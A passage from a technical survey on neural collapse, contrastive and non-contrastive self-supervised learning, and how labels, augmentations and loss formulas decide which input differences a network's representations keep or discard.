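- Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, at the widest angle that K equal directions allow.
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues also prove that the first two properties imply the last two if the classifier's weights are the best for the representations it receives.

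To track the first property, they compare the variation within classes to the variation between them. Let Σ_W be the covariance of the images around their own class means, Σ_B the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and K the number of classes. The measure is

trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only along the directions in which the class means differ. The value falls towards 0 as the classes shrink relative to the gaps between them.

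This measure ignores variation within a class along directions in which the class means don't differ. Suppose shape is the label in the lopsided representation of the four coloured shapes, with ±3 for shape and ±1 for colour. The class means differ only along the shape axis, and points within a class differ only in colour, so the measure is exactly 0 even though the colour is still there. A simpler ratio, trace(Σ_W)/trace(Σ_B), counts variation in every direction and comes to 1/9, or about 0.11. A low value of the first measure is therefore good evidence for the clustering version of the claim but weaker evidence for the invariance version.

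The class means form a simplex (in full, a simplex equiangular tight frame). If the K class means are scaled to length 1 and the angle between every two of them has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c must be at least −1/(K − 1). In a simplex, c equals this minimum, so the points sum to zero.

| Number of classes | Cosine between class means | Angle | Distance between class means of length 1 |
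|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 1.73 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | 1.41 |

Three classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With two classes, the cosine between their directions is −1, which gives the shape-only representation if the labels are shapes and the colour-only representation if they are colours. With 1,000 classes, the directions are almost perpendicular, but so are random directions in a high-dimensional space. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of the last layer in a typical ImageNet ResNet, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from 0 by about 0.02. Near-right angles between ImageNet classes are therefore weak evidence of collapse. Papyan and colleagues also measured the spread of the cosines, which shrank as training continued.

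Complete collapse would make all three versions of the claim true at the last layer for the training images. Images would cluster by label, and every difference within a class would disappear. The table of centred dot products would contain one value for images of the same class and another for images of different classes, and the ratio of these values would be the same in every network. Any two networks trained on the same labels would then have a linear CKA of 1. Collapse would also erase the resemblances between classes, so in a collapsed CIFAR-10 network, a cat would be as far from a dog as from a lorry.

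### A model without an architecture

Most of the theory relies on the unconstrained features model. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, set it out in a form close to ordinary training. A large network can fit almost any assignment of representations to its training images, so the model leaves out the layers that compute them and treats each image's last-layer representation as a list of free numbers. Training then means choosing the representations h, the classifier weights w and the biases b that minimise

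average loss + (λ_W/2) Σ‖w‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ‖h‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²

The last three terms stand in for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Real weight decay penalizes the weights of every layer rather than the representations, but small weights keep the representations small too. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each penalty and saw similar collapse and similar accuracy (78.4% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary weight decay and 77.9% with the model's version).

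The formula contains the labels and only one detail of the architecture, the number of units in the last layer, which the proof requires to be at least the number of classes. Pixels, depth, convolution and attention don't appear in the formula, so they can't affect which arrangement is best.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when the classes are equally large, every optimum of this formula is a collapsed simplex. They also prove that when there are more units than classes, every point where the slope is zero is either an optimum or a point from which the loss still falls in some direction, so there are no worse minima where training could get stuck.

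The reason for the result is easiest to see with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For an image of class k with scores z it is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ)), summed over the wrong classes j

If a red circle and a blue circle are both labelled "circle", then for any fixed classifier weights, the loss plus the penalty on the length of the representation h is the same function of h for both images. This function has a single minimum because the loss is convex and the penalty is strictly convex, so both circles have the same optimal h. A direction that encoded only colour would add to the penalty without reducing the loss. Each class therefore shrinks to a point. The same argument applies to squared error, which is also convex.

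The angles take a few more steps. Let hₖ be the shared point of class k, and let its margin mₖ be the score of the correct class minus the average score of the wrong ones. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, use the inequality

loss ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−mₖ))

which becomes an equality when all the wrong classes have the same score. The right-hand side is convex in the margin, so for a given average margin the total loss is lowest when every class has the same one. The average margin is

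(1/(K − 1)) Σ (wₖ − w̄)·hₖ

where w̄ is the mean of the classifier's weight lists. For a fixed total penalty, this sum is largest when w̄ is zero and each hₖ points the same way as wₖ. These conditions leave only one arrangement. The class points have equal lengths, every two have the same dot product, and they sum to zero, which makes the cosine −1/(K − 1). (If the penalties are too heavy, everything shrinks to zero instead.)

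The loss depends on the angles between classes. For example, suppose three class points of length 2 lie in a plane, and the classifier weights equal the points. If the points are 120° apart, each image scores 4 for the correct class and −2 for the others, and the loss is 0.005. If they are at 0°, 90° and 180°, the penalty is unchanged but the average loss is 0.024, about five times as high. The middle class contributes about half of the total loss because it is only 90° from both of its neighbours.

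With squared error, the target is a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. For three classes, the targets are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. The penalty shrinks them all by the same factor, so without a bias the best class points are also perpendicular. If the bias is free, it can supply the average score, which is 1/K for K classes, and the class points then only have to represent the remainder, which forms a simplex.

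These two arrangements have the same geometry. Subtracting the mean from K perpendicular vectors of equal length turns them into a simplex, and shifting them all together leaves the distances between them unchanged. CKA also subtracts the mean, so it gives the same result for both.

The activation function can cause the same kind of shift. Many networks apply ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, just before the classifier. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie et al., 2022) proves that when representations can't be negative, the best class points are perpendicular, even with cross-entropy. The architecture moves all the points together. With three collapsed classes, the cosine between any two class points in such a network is therefore 0 if they aren't centred first, rather than the −0.5 one might expect.

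Zhu and colleagues also fixed the classifier weights at a simplex and trained only the other layers. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, these networks collapsed as far as networks that learned those weights, and were just as accurate.

### Are real networks free enough?

In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) point out that practical networks typically stop short of exact collapse, for instance because deep layers can't arbitrarily change intermediate representations that are far from collapsed. They analyse a model in which the final representation has to stay close to a given earlier one, and prove that variation within classes shrinks relative to that earlier representation. The earlier representation still affects the result in this model, so anything that shaped it can too, including the architecture.

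Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, mention two further criticisms of the free model. Gradient descent follows a different course in a full network, and the weight-decay penalty for producing a given representation depends on the images. They answer the second criticism by proving that as residual networks and transformers get deeper, their best possible solutions approach those of the free model.

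Both kinds of network consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input, and weight decay penalises the same overall change less in a deeper network. Suppose a network with a single unit has to multiply its input by e, about 2.72. One block that multiplies by 1 + x needs x = 1.72, and the penalty is x² = 2.95. Ten blocks in a row need only x = 0.105 each, and their squares add up to 0.11. For a hundred blocks, the total is 0.01.

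Súkeník and colleagues extend this to a whole dataset by dividing the blocks into groups, one for each training image. Each group moves its image along a smooth path to the ideal position. As the number of blocks grows, the total penalty for this movement approaches zero. This leaves only the loss and the penalty on the classifier's weights, which are the terms of the free model. The best solutions of the full network must therefore lie close to the free model's optimum. The gap is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of blocks, so a network four times as deep can be about twice as close.

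The theorem requires the network to normalise its representations, the classes to be equally large, and identical inputs to have the same label. The last condition rules out ordinary language-model training, in which the same text can continue in many ways. The residual networks in the proof use full weight matrices, whereas image ResNets are convolutional.

The number of weight layers in each block also matters. The main theorem allows one weight layer in the feed-forward part of a block, while standard transformers have two. A correction that passes through two small weights is proportional to their product, so both weights must be larger, and the total penalty no longer shrinks to zero as depth increases. For these networks, Súkeník and colleagues' result requires weight decay to weaken in all but the last layer as depth increases. They also describe a dataset on which such networks don't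 reach collapse if weight decay stays constant.

A proof about the best solution doesn't show that training finds it. The construction in the proof uses at least one block for every training image, which would mean 50,000 blocks for CIFAR-10, although real networks can move many images at once and may need far fewer. In experiments at more practical depths, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 passes through MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, and collapse became tighter with depth. They measured collapse with the ratio that counts variation in every direction, so the result is evidence for invariance as well as clustering. However, they reported only the runs that converged, and few people train a classifier for that long.

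The theory does not cover new images either. Different networks can put the training images at the same points and still place other images differently. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with three optimisation methods, and all three led to collapse, but accuracy on test images differed notably. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which test images did not collapse at all. In the experiments by Papyan and colleagues, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between zero training error and the end of training, but on ImageNet it fell by 1.0 points for ResNet and 2.7 for DenseNet.

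This limit may help explain why Ciernik and colleagues found supervised classifiers so inconsistent from one dataset to another. The labels fix the geometry of the training classes, but they put much weaker constraints on where a network places satellite images or flowers it wasn't trained on.

### Several loss formulas, one arrangement

Zhou and colleagues extended the proof to two popular variants of cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. Label smoothing slightly softens the targets, and focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. In the free model, cross-entropy and both variants have the same optimum apart from rotation and scale. Squared error also leads to collapse, but this needs a separate proof.

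Zhou and colleagues then trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes with each of the four losses. All four networks collapsed, and their accuracy on test images was nearly the same. The losses differed more when the networks were narrower or the training was shorter. They conclude that when one of these losses outperforms another, training has stopped before reaching the shared optimum.

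At the optimum, the labels affect the clusters far more than the choice among these formulas does. A network forms the same clusters with label smoothing as with cross-entropy, but it forms different ones if it is trained on colour labels instead of shape labels. Some other losses are exceptions because researchers designed them to prevent collapse and keep representations varied.

Training also matters, because networks with the same optimum can approach it at different speeds. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, compared the two losses by training networks on three image datasets, also for 800 passes. The networks with label smoothing collapsed sooner and further. Among networks with equally tight classes, those with label smoothing were closer to a simplex. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way label smoothing pushes the scores of the wrong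 classes towards equality. They also show that in the free model, label smoothing makes the loss surface around the optimum better conditioned, which lets gradient descent converge faster.

These findings suggest why Muttenthaler and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced agreement with human judgements, a result that otherwise seems to contradict the theory. If the networks with and without label smoothing had both collapsed completely, they would have represented the training images equivalently. But published ImageNet networks are usually some way from complete collapse, and label smoothing takes them closer to an arrangement in which all classes are equally far apart. That would remove the resemblances between categories that people use to pick the odd one out. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation directly, and Muttenthaler and colleagues used images from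 outside the training set.

### How soon networks collapse

The theory describes an endpoint, so architecture could still affect how quickly a network gets there. Rupa (2026) measured this in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, mostly in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Each network trained for 200 passes with cross-entropy and then switched to squared error. Rupa counted a network as collapsed once variation within classes fell below 1% of variation between them, as measured by the ratio that includes every direction. The table gives averages over three runs. The feature norm is the average length of the last-layer representations at the moment of collapse.

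| Network | Passes until collapse | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, weight decay 0.0001 | 297 | 1.08 |
| 7 layers | 340 | 1.11 |
| 128 units per layer | 383 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 units per layer | 257 | 1.08 |
| Weight decay 0.00001 | 380 | 1.04 |
| Weight decay 0.0005 | No collapse | – |

Width, depth and weight decay changed the timing by up to about half, while the feature norm stayed between 1.0 and 1.25. The failure to collapse at the highest weight decay, 0.0005, is specific to this set-up. Papyan and colleagues used the same value for most of their networks but a different optimisation method, and those networks did collapse.

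The choice of activation function changed the feature norm more. In Rupa's main comparison, the norm ranges from 1.03 for leaky ReLU to 3.26 for SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but Rupa measured the networks at different degrees of collapse. At a common threshold of 5%, the average norm ranges from 1.33 for tanh to 2.12 for GELU. SiLU doesn't reliably reach that threshold. ReLU averages 1.81 with a standard deviation of 0.59 over three runs, so the order of the activation functions is uncertain.

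Changing the architecture could have a much larger effect. On MNIST the feature norm at collapse was 5.87 for a small ResNet and 1.05 for the fully connected network. On CIFAR-10 the norms were 1.52 and 0.90, with a looser threshold for the fully connected network. Rupa calculates from the free model that the norm should be about 0.95 for ten classes, whatever the architecture. This is close to the norms of the fully connected networks but far below that of the ResNet on MNIST, so the free model does not predict the overall scale of the representation. Scale has no effect on CKA or on the angles between classes, so two networks with very different norms can still have the same collapsed geometry.

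Rupa also trained one network with cross-entropy alone. It had not collapsed after 600 passes, although it had labelled at least 99% of the training images correctly since pass 20. Its ratio never fell below 0.076 and ended at 0.114, almost the same as for the lopsided representation of the four shapes. At that ratio, the clusters are very clear, but representations within each class still differ. This result comes from a single run on an easy dataset, and Papyan and colleagues saw strong collapse with cross-entropy in fewer passes. The results may disagree partly because Papyan and colleagues used a measure that leaves out directions in which the class means don't differ.

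### Random labels

If the labels determine the clusters, meaningless labels should produce clusters too. Zhu and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained fully connected networks and ResNet-18 at several widths. The wide networks memorised the random labels, and their representations collapsed into a tight cluster for each label. Narrower networks made more errors on the training images and collapsed less.

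When the labels were random, a frog and a ship with the same label ended up close together, while two nearly identical frogs with different labels ended up far apart. This is strong evidence that the labels determine the last-layer geometry of the training images. The training images in a tight cluster may therefore have nothing in common except their label. Architecture still matters, because the free model describes a network well only if the network is wide enough to fit the labels.

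A network trained on random labels does differ somewhat from one trained on true labels. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compares two such convolutional networks by their margins, which measure how clearly the correct class beats the others. The margins were smaller with random labels. After 200 passes through the training data, they also still varied widely across images, whereas complete collapse would make them identical.

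The difference is clearer on new images. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes after redrawing between 2.5% and 40% of the labels at random. To fit the noisy labels, a network has to pull similar images apart. The further it moved the relabelled images from the test images of their true class, the more loosely the test images clustered. This relationship followed nearly the same line with cross-entropy and label smoothing, but label smoothing led to less memorisation at the same noise level. Tight clusters of test images are therefore better evidence than tight clusters of training images that a network has found something the images share.

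### Class clusters in networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks are trained without class labels, so this theory does not predict that their classes will shrink to points. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2024) compared three supervised and seven self-supervised networks, all with the ResNet-50 architecture and trained on ImageNet. They showed the networks images of 64 three-dimensional objects in varying positions, sizes and orientations against different backgrounds.

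The representations of all the images of one object category form a cloud, which Kuoch and colleagues call a manifold. They estimated its radius R and its dimension D, roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, and combined these into a capacity that measures how easily a linear classifier can separate such clouds:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

For example, a cloud with radius 1 and dimension 10 has a capacity of 0.2. Halving the radius raises the capacity to 0.5, and halving the dimension instead raises it to 0.4.

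In the later layers, the supervised networks' clouds had smaller radii and fewer dimensions than those of the self-supervised networks, and therefore higher capacity. The correlations between the centres of the clouds were similar in both groups, so training with labels had mainly changed the clouds' size. The images were new to the networks, so some of the compression carries over beyond the training set, though the clouds were still far from being points. Kuoch and colleagues report averages for the two groups, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the augmentations that self-supervised methods use.

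The larger clouds in the self-supervised networks were also oriented more similarly. In networks whose clouds were better aligned, a linear regression could predict properties such as an object's position or size more accurately. These properties are nuisance variation for a classifier, and the self-supervised networks kept more of them in a form that carries over across categories.

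## What decides which differences between inputs a network ignores?

A classifier can ignore any difference between inputs that never changes the label. Self-supervised networks have no labels, but they also lose some differences. In many methods, the training pairs determine which ones, as in the earlier example of the four coloured shapes.

### From a pair of images to an invariance

SimCLR's loss is one form of a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, write it for a positive pair, x and y, and a set of negatives nᵢ as

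loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(nᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

where f(x) is the network's output for x, scaled to length 1, and τ is the temperature. This is the cross-entropy loss for a multiple-choice question: which of these images is the partner of y?

Let x be the red circle, y the blue circle and the two squares the negatives, with τ = 1. In the shape-and-colour representation, the blue circle has a dot product of 0 with the red circle, −1 with the red square and 0 with the blue square. The loss is

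−log [ e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁰) ] ≈ 0.86

In the shape-only representation, the blue circle has a dot product of 1 with the red circle and −1 with each square, which gives

−log [ e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹) ] ≈ 0.24

So the network can lower its loss by dropping colour.

The lopsided representation, with a weight of 3 for shape and 1 for colour, has a loss of 0.31, which is already almost nine tenths of the reduction that removing colour entirely would achieve. Even less is left to gain at the low temperatures that most methods use. At τ = 0.1, the same representation has a loss of about 0.0000001. A real batch contains harder negatives than these two squares, but the example shows how a contrastive loss can produce clear clusters without full invariance.

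Contrastive training also keeps differences that a classifier would lose. Suppose each shape comes in two sizes and the augmentation still changes only the colour. The pair is now a large red circle and a large blue circle, and the negatives are a large square, a small circle and a small square. A representation of shape alone has a loss of 0.82 because it puts the small circle at the same point as the large ones, while a representation of shape and size has a loss of 0.63. Size doesn't help a classifier trained on shape labels, but here it helps distinguish the partner from the negatives, as does anything else the augmentation leaves unchanged.

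### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola separate two effects of this loss. Alignment is the average squared distance between the two members of a pair. Uniformity measures how evenly the outputs spread over the sphere of vectors with length 1:

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over positive pairs

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(z)‖²) over pairs of inputs drawn at random

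Lower is better for both. For the four images, with the two circles as the positive pair and uniformity averaged over every two different images, the values are:

| Representation | InfoNCE loss | Alignment | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, equal weight | 0.86 | 2 | −4.40 |
| Shape and colour, weights 3 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.4 | −1.90 |
| Shape only | 0.24 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Colour only | 2.24 | 4 | −1.10 |
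| All images at one point | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows representation collapse, a failure in which the network gives every input the same output. In neural collapse, by contrast, the classes stay apart. Alignment alone would permit representation collapse, so every method that trains on pairs needs a way to keep the outputs spread out. Ignoring colour improves alignment but worsens uniformity, and the InfoNCE loss determines the balance between them.

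Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) · average of f(x)·f(y) + average over x of log [ average over z of exp(f(x)·f(z)/τ) ]

The first term is lowest when the network maps both members of every pair to the same point, and the second is lowest when the outputs cover the sphere evenly. A network can't achieve both exactly on a finite training set, because perfect alignment puts all the altered copies of an image at one point and leaves gaps between the points for different images.

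Like the unconstrained features model, this theorem considers every possible function from inputs to outputs, so the architecture plays no part in it. But it fixes much less of the geometry. Neural collapse determines the distance between any two training images, up to scale. Here, swapping the cats and the lorries on the sphere wouldn't change the loss, as long as partners stay together and the sphere stays evenly covered. If a contrastive network puts cats near dogs, something besides the loss must help explain it, such as crops of cats that look like crops of dogs, the architecture or the course of training.

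Wang and Isola tested the two measures on several hundred networks. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, the most accurate networks had low values of both. They also continued training a network that had been trained at a poor temperature. Its accuracy fell when they optimised only one measure and rose when they optimised both. Training on a weighted sum of the two measures worked slightly better than InfoNCE on STL-10 (81.2% against 80.5%) but worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (73.8% against 77.5%), so the two measures don't capture everything that InfoNCE does.

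### Content and style

An augmentation alters some properties of an image and leaves others alone. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the unaltered properties content and the others style. In their model, hidden variables c (content) and s (style) generate an image, and the augmented image has the same c but a new s. The network g minimises

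average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where x′ is the augmented image and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs fill the available space evenly. InfoNCE approximates this loss when there are many negatives. The theorem states that at the minimum g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the output contains all of the content and none of the style.

The output must depend on content alone, because if it depended on style, the augmentation would change it for some fraction of the images and the first term would be above zero. The output must also fill its space evenly, and a smooth function that does this with as many outputs as content variables must be invertible, so no content is lost.

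The theorem requires several conditions:

- The process that generates images is smooth and invertible, so each image has only one possible set of hidden variables.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of values can occur.
- The augmentation never changes the content, and it has some chance of changing each style variable to any nearby value.
- The output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables.
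- Training reaches the best possible solution, with unlimited data.

The theorem doesn't require content and style to be independent, which makes it more realistic than much earlier work. Style may therefore remain predictable from the representation. If most circles are red, colour can be guessed well from a representation of shape alone. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a regression on the learned representation recovered content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98) in every setting. For style, R² was 0.07 when all the variables were independent but 0.80 in the setting where content influenced style.

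The team then rendered images of seven three-dimensional objects under a coloured spotlight and trained a ResNet-18 on them with SimCLR's loss, changing only the augmentation. The table shows how well they could predict each property from the network's output. The figures for class are the accuracy of a linear classifier, where guessing would give 0.14, and the others are R².

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
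|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

This strongly supports the invariance version of the claim. With the architecture, images and loss formula held fixed, adding colour distortion to large crops reduced R² for the background hue from 1.00 to 0.01. The same change raised the score for object class from 0.28 to 0.97, but it would ruin the representation for a task that depends on colour, such as judging whether fruit is ripe. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that augmentations need to be chosen with particular care in medical imaging, where a property that seems like style may matter to the diagnosis.

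But the networks did not keep all of the content. Class is always content, because no augmentation turns a cow into a horse, yet with small crops the classifier did no better than guessing. Two crops of one image share a background colour, which was apparently enough to match them. When the team instead produced the pairs by rendering the scene again with different hidden variables, the classifier scored 1.00 every time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that ordinary augmentations break the theorem's conditions, for instance by changing several variables together or adding kinds of variation that the original images lack.

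The paper also concludes that crops and colour distortion together leave class as the only content, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. With small crops and colour distortion, the spotlight's position could still be predicted from the representation with an R² of 0.93. This can't be a by-product of class, because the spotlight's position and the class were chosen independently.

### When more than one feature would do

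The small-crop result raises a problem that also arises when networks are trained with labels. Several features may satisfy an objective equally well, and a network needs only one of them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this in *What shapes feature representations?* by generating images in which they controlled an object's shape, texture and colour. They trained two convolutional architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these features, then used linear probes to test which features could be decoded from the upper layers.

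Much of the information was present before training. In an untrained AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, and shape was easier to identify than texture. Training strengthened the labelled feature and weakened the others, but a probe could still identify the weakened features more often than chance. The networks were therefore only partly invariant to those features, as expected of networks that stop well short of complete collapse.

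In one experiment, two features predicted the label equally well. When every shape had its own colour, the trained networks represented colour strongly and shape much less. In parts of AlexNet, shape was harder to identify than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. When shape and texture were paired instead, the networks represented shape more strongly. The order of colour, shape, then texture was the same in both architectures, and it matched how easily a probe could identify each feature in the untrained networks.

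A network could also rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small fully connected network inputs of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each input carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which needs at least one hidden layer. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed only 80% of the time.

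The objective limits which features a network can use, but when several would work, which ones it uses seems to depend on how easy they are to extract at the start of training. Architecture could therefore affect invariance, since the structure of an untrained network determines which features are easy to extract. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because AlexNet and ResNet-50 are both convolutional and the features ranked in the same order in both.

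The same study covers nearly every combination of objective and architecture, which a fair comparison requires. Hermann and Lampinen used representational similarity analysis and found that the task affected similarity far more than the architecture or the choice of layer did. Networks trained on different tasks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other. Similarity between two networks trained on the same task also varied, from 0.62 for shape to 0.41 for texture, so a shared objective doesn't guarantee high similarity.

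Similarity scores can miss a feature that a network represents. A network trained to output both the easy and the hard feature had almost the same geometry as one trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. The first network did represent the hard feature, but that feature contributed too little to the distances between representations to show up in the score.

### Training without negatives

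Other self-supervised methods don't use negatives, and some don't use pairs either. In masked prediction, the network sees part of an input and fills in the rest. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) observe in *LeJEPA* that reconstruction forces a representation to be as informative about the input as possible. Suppose a network sees the left half of each of the four images and must predict the colour of the right half, coded as +1 for red and −1 for blue. With the shape-only representation, the network's best guess is always 0, which gives a squared error of 1. A representation that keeps colour can reduce the error to 0.

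The speech models of Chung and colleagues fit this account. The model that filled in masked sound kept far more information about the speaker than the contrastive model whose negatives shared the speaker's voice. For images, the evidence is less direct. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) lists linear-probe scores on ImageNet for several published methods. MAE, which reconstructs masked pixels, reaches 75.1%, while DINO, which trains on pairs of views, reaches 78.2% with a smaller network and a quarter as many passes through the data. We would expect this gap if MAE kept more detail irrelevant to the category, but accuracy alone can't show what either network keeps.

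In self-distillation methods such as DINO, the network learns to match the output of a second network, usually a slowly updated copy of itself, for another view of the same image. Decorrelation methods such as VICReg and Barlow Twins also pull the representations of the two views together, but they prevent representation collapse by penalising correlations between units, which discourages units from carrying the same information. Like SimCLR, all these methods therefore reward the network for ignoring whatever the augmentation changes, but they differ in how they keep the outputs spread out.

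Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, show that even this difference is small for contrastive and decorrelation losses. Let X be the matrix of outputs, with one row per image and one column per unit. A simple contrastive penalty C is the sum of the squared dot products between different rows, and a decorrelation penalty D is the same sum for different columns. The two are related by

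C + Σᵢ ‖row i‖⁴ = D + Σⱼ ‖column j‖⁴

Both sides equal the sum of the squared entries of XXᵀ, which is also the sum of the squared entries of XᵀX. (The two forms of CKA depend on the same fact.) In the shape-and-colour representation, C is 16 and D is 0. If both units carried shape, C would be 48 and D would be 32, so replacing the second copy of shape with colour lowers both penalties by 32. Whenever the rows and columns have fixed lengths, as they do here, the two penalties differ only by a constant, so the same representations minimise both.

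Practical methods usually fix only one set of lengths, and SimCLR's penalty has a different form from C, so Garrido and colleagues also ran experiments. They changed VICReg into SimCLR in steps, keeping the ResNet-50 architecture, ImageNet photographs and augmentations the same. After 100 passes, VICReg reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet. A version with SimCLR's exponential penalty reached 68.0%, and a version that also compared images instead of units reached 67.9%. SimCLR reached 66.3% with its original settings and 68.6% after they tuned its temperature and learning rate.

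The projector's size affected accuracy more than the choice between the two families of loss did. This part of the architecture is a network that sits between the representation and the loss during training, and engineers usually discard it afterwards. With a small projector, VICReg's best score was 64.6%, 3.5 points lower than with a large one.

Garrido and colleagues also compared the representations with linear CKA and found that networks trained with different losses were about as similar as networks trained with the same loss. They suggest that an earlier study found low similarity between such methods because the published models it compared had different projectors and augmentations. The result is good evidence that the loss formula has little effect on the main features of the geometry, but CKA could miss differences in weaker features. The experiments cover only SimCLR, VICReg and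 the versions in between. The link to self-distillation comes from mathematical analyses of simplified networks.

These experiments kept the pairs the same, so they can't show how much the pairs matter. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the rendered-object experiment with Barlow Twins in place of SimCLR and got mostly the same results for each augmentation. Changing the augmentation, however, could erase a property or make it almost perfectly readable. Among methods that train on pairs, what a network ignores appears to depend far more on the choice of pairs than on the formula.

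### Should the outputs form a Gaussian cloud?

LeJEPA explicitly includes the overall shape of the representation in its training objective. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which a network learns to predict the representation of one view of an input from that of another. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the outputs should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

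Balestriero and LeCun's argument concerns tasks that have not been chosen yet. When a linear probe is fitted to noisy data, the total variance of its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λₖ, where λₖ is the variance of the representation along direction k. This sum is 1.11 for a lopsided representation with variances of 9 and 1, but 0.4 when the same total variance is split equally into 5 and 5. They also prove that when the probe has a penalty on large weights, there is always some task for which an uneven representation is worse than an even one. For two kinds of non-linear probe, they identify the isotropic Gaussian as the best distribution for the representation.

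LeJEPA adds a penalty called SIGReg to the alignment term. At each training step, SIGReg projects the outputs onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a Gaussian. If the projections are Gaussian in every direction, the whole distribution must be Gaussian too. In high dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian distribution lies close to the surface of a sphere, so the target is similar to the uniformity that InfoNCE rewards. A Gaussian has no gaps, so at the exact optimum the classes would be neighbouring regions of one distribution, without the empty space that separates them in neural collapse.

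Das and Chaudhari dispute both the method and the target. They show that SIGReg is a weak test. With 256 images and 64 dimensions, they constructed outputs that spanned only 48 dimensions, and the test accepted every batch as Gaussian. It still accepted 90% of batches that spanned only 32. In trained LeJEPA networks, the effective number of dimensions was also far below the nominal number.

Their second objection is that alignment works against a Gaussian cloud. If all views of image i have an output of length ρᵢ, the alignment term is proportional to

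Σᵢ ρᵢ² Dᵢ

where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Take an ambiguous image with D = 0.4 and a clear one with D = 0.1, and suppose that one output has length 2 and the other length 1. The sum is 1.7 if the ambiguous image has the longer output and 0.8 if the clear image does. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter outputs. Because ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, length comes to depend on direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari found this dependence in networks trained with SIGReg as well as in those trained with their own replacement, PolarReg.

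A comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, tested the target itself, using the same transformer throughout. SIGReg reached 78.9%. An early version of PolarReg reached 80.0% when it also penalised any dependence between length and direction, and 81.0% without that penalty. This is fairly direct evidence against requiring independence on natural images. It doesn't refute Balestriero and LeCun's theorems, because they concern the worst case over all possible tasks and classifying ImageNet images is only one kind of task.

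The finished version of PolarReg also beat LeJEPA on the full ImageNet, by 75.5% to 72.1% after 100 passes with a medium-sized transformer, so the formula can still change accuracy by a few points. Some of that gap may reflect faster learning, since PolarReg needs fewer passes to reach a given score. Das and Chaudhari did not measure how similar the resulting representations are.

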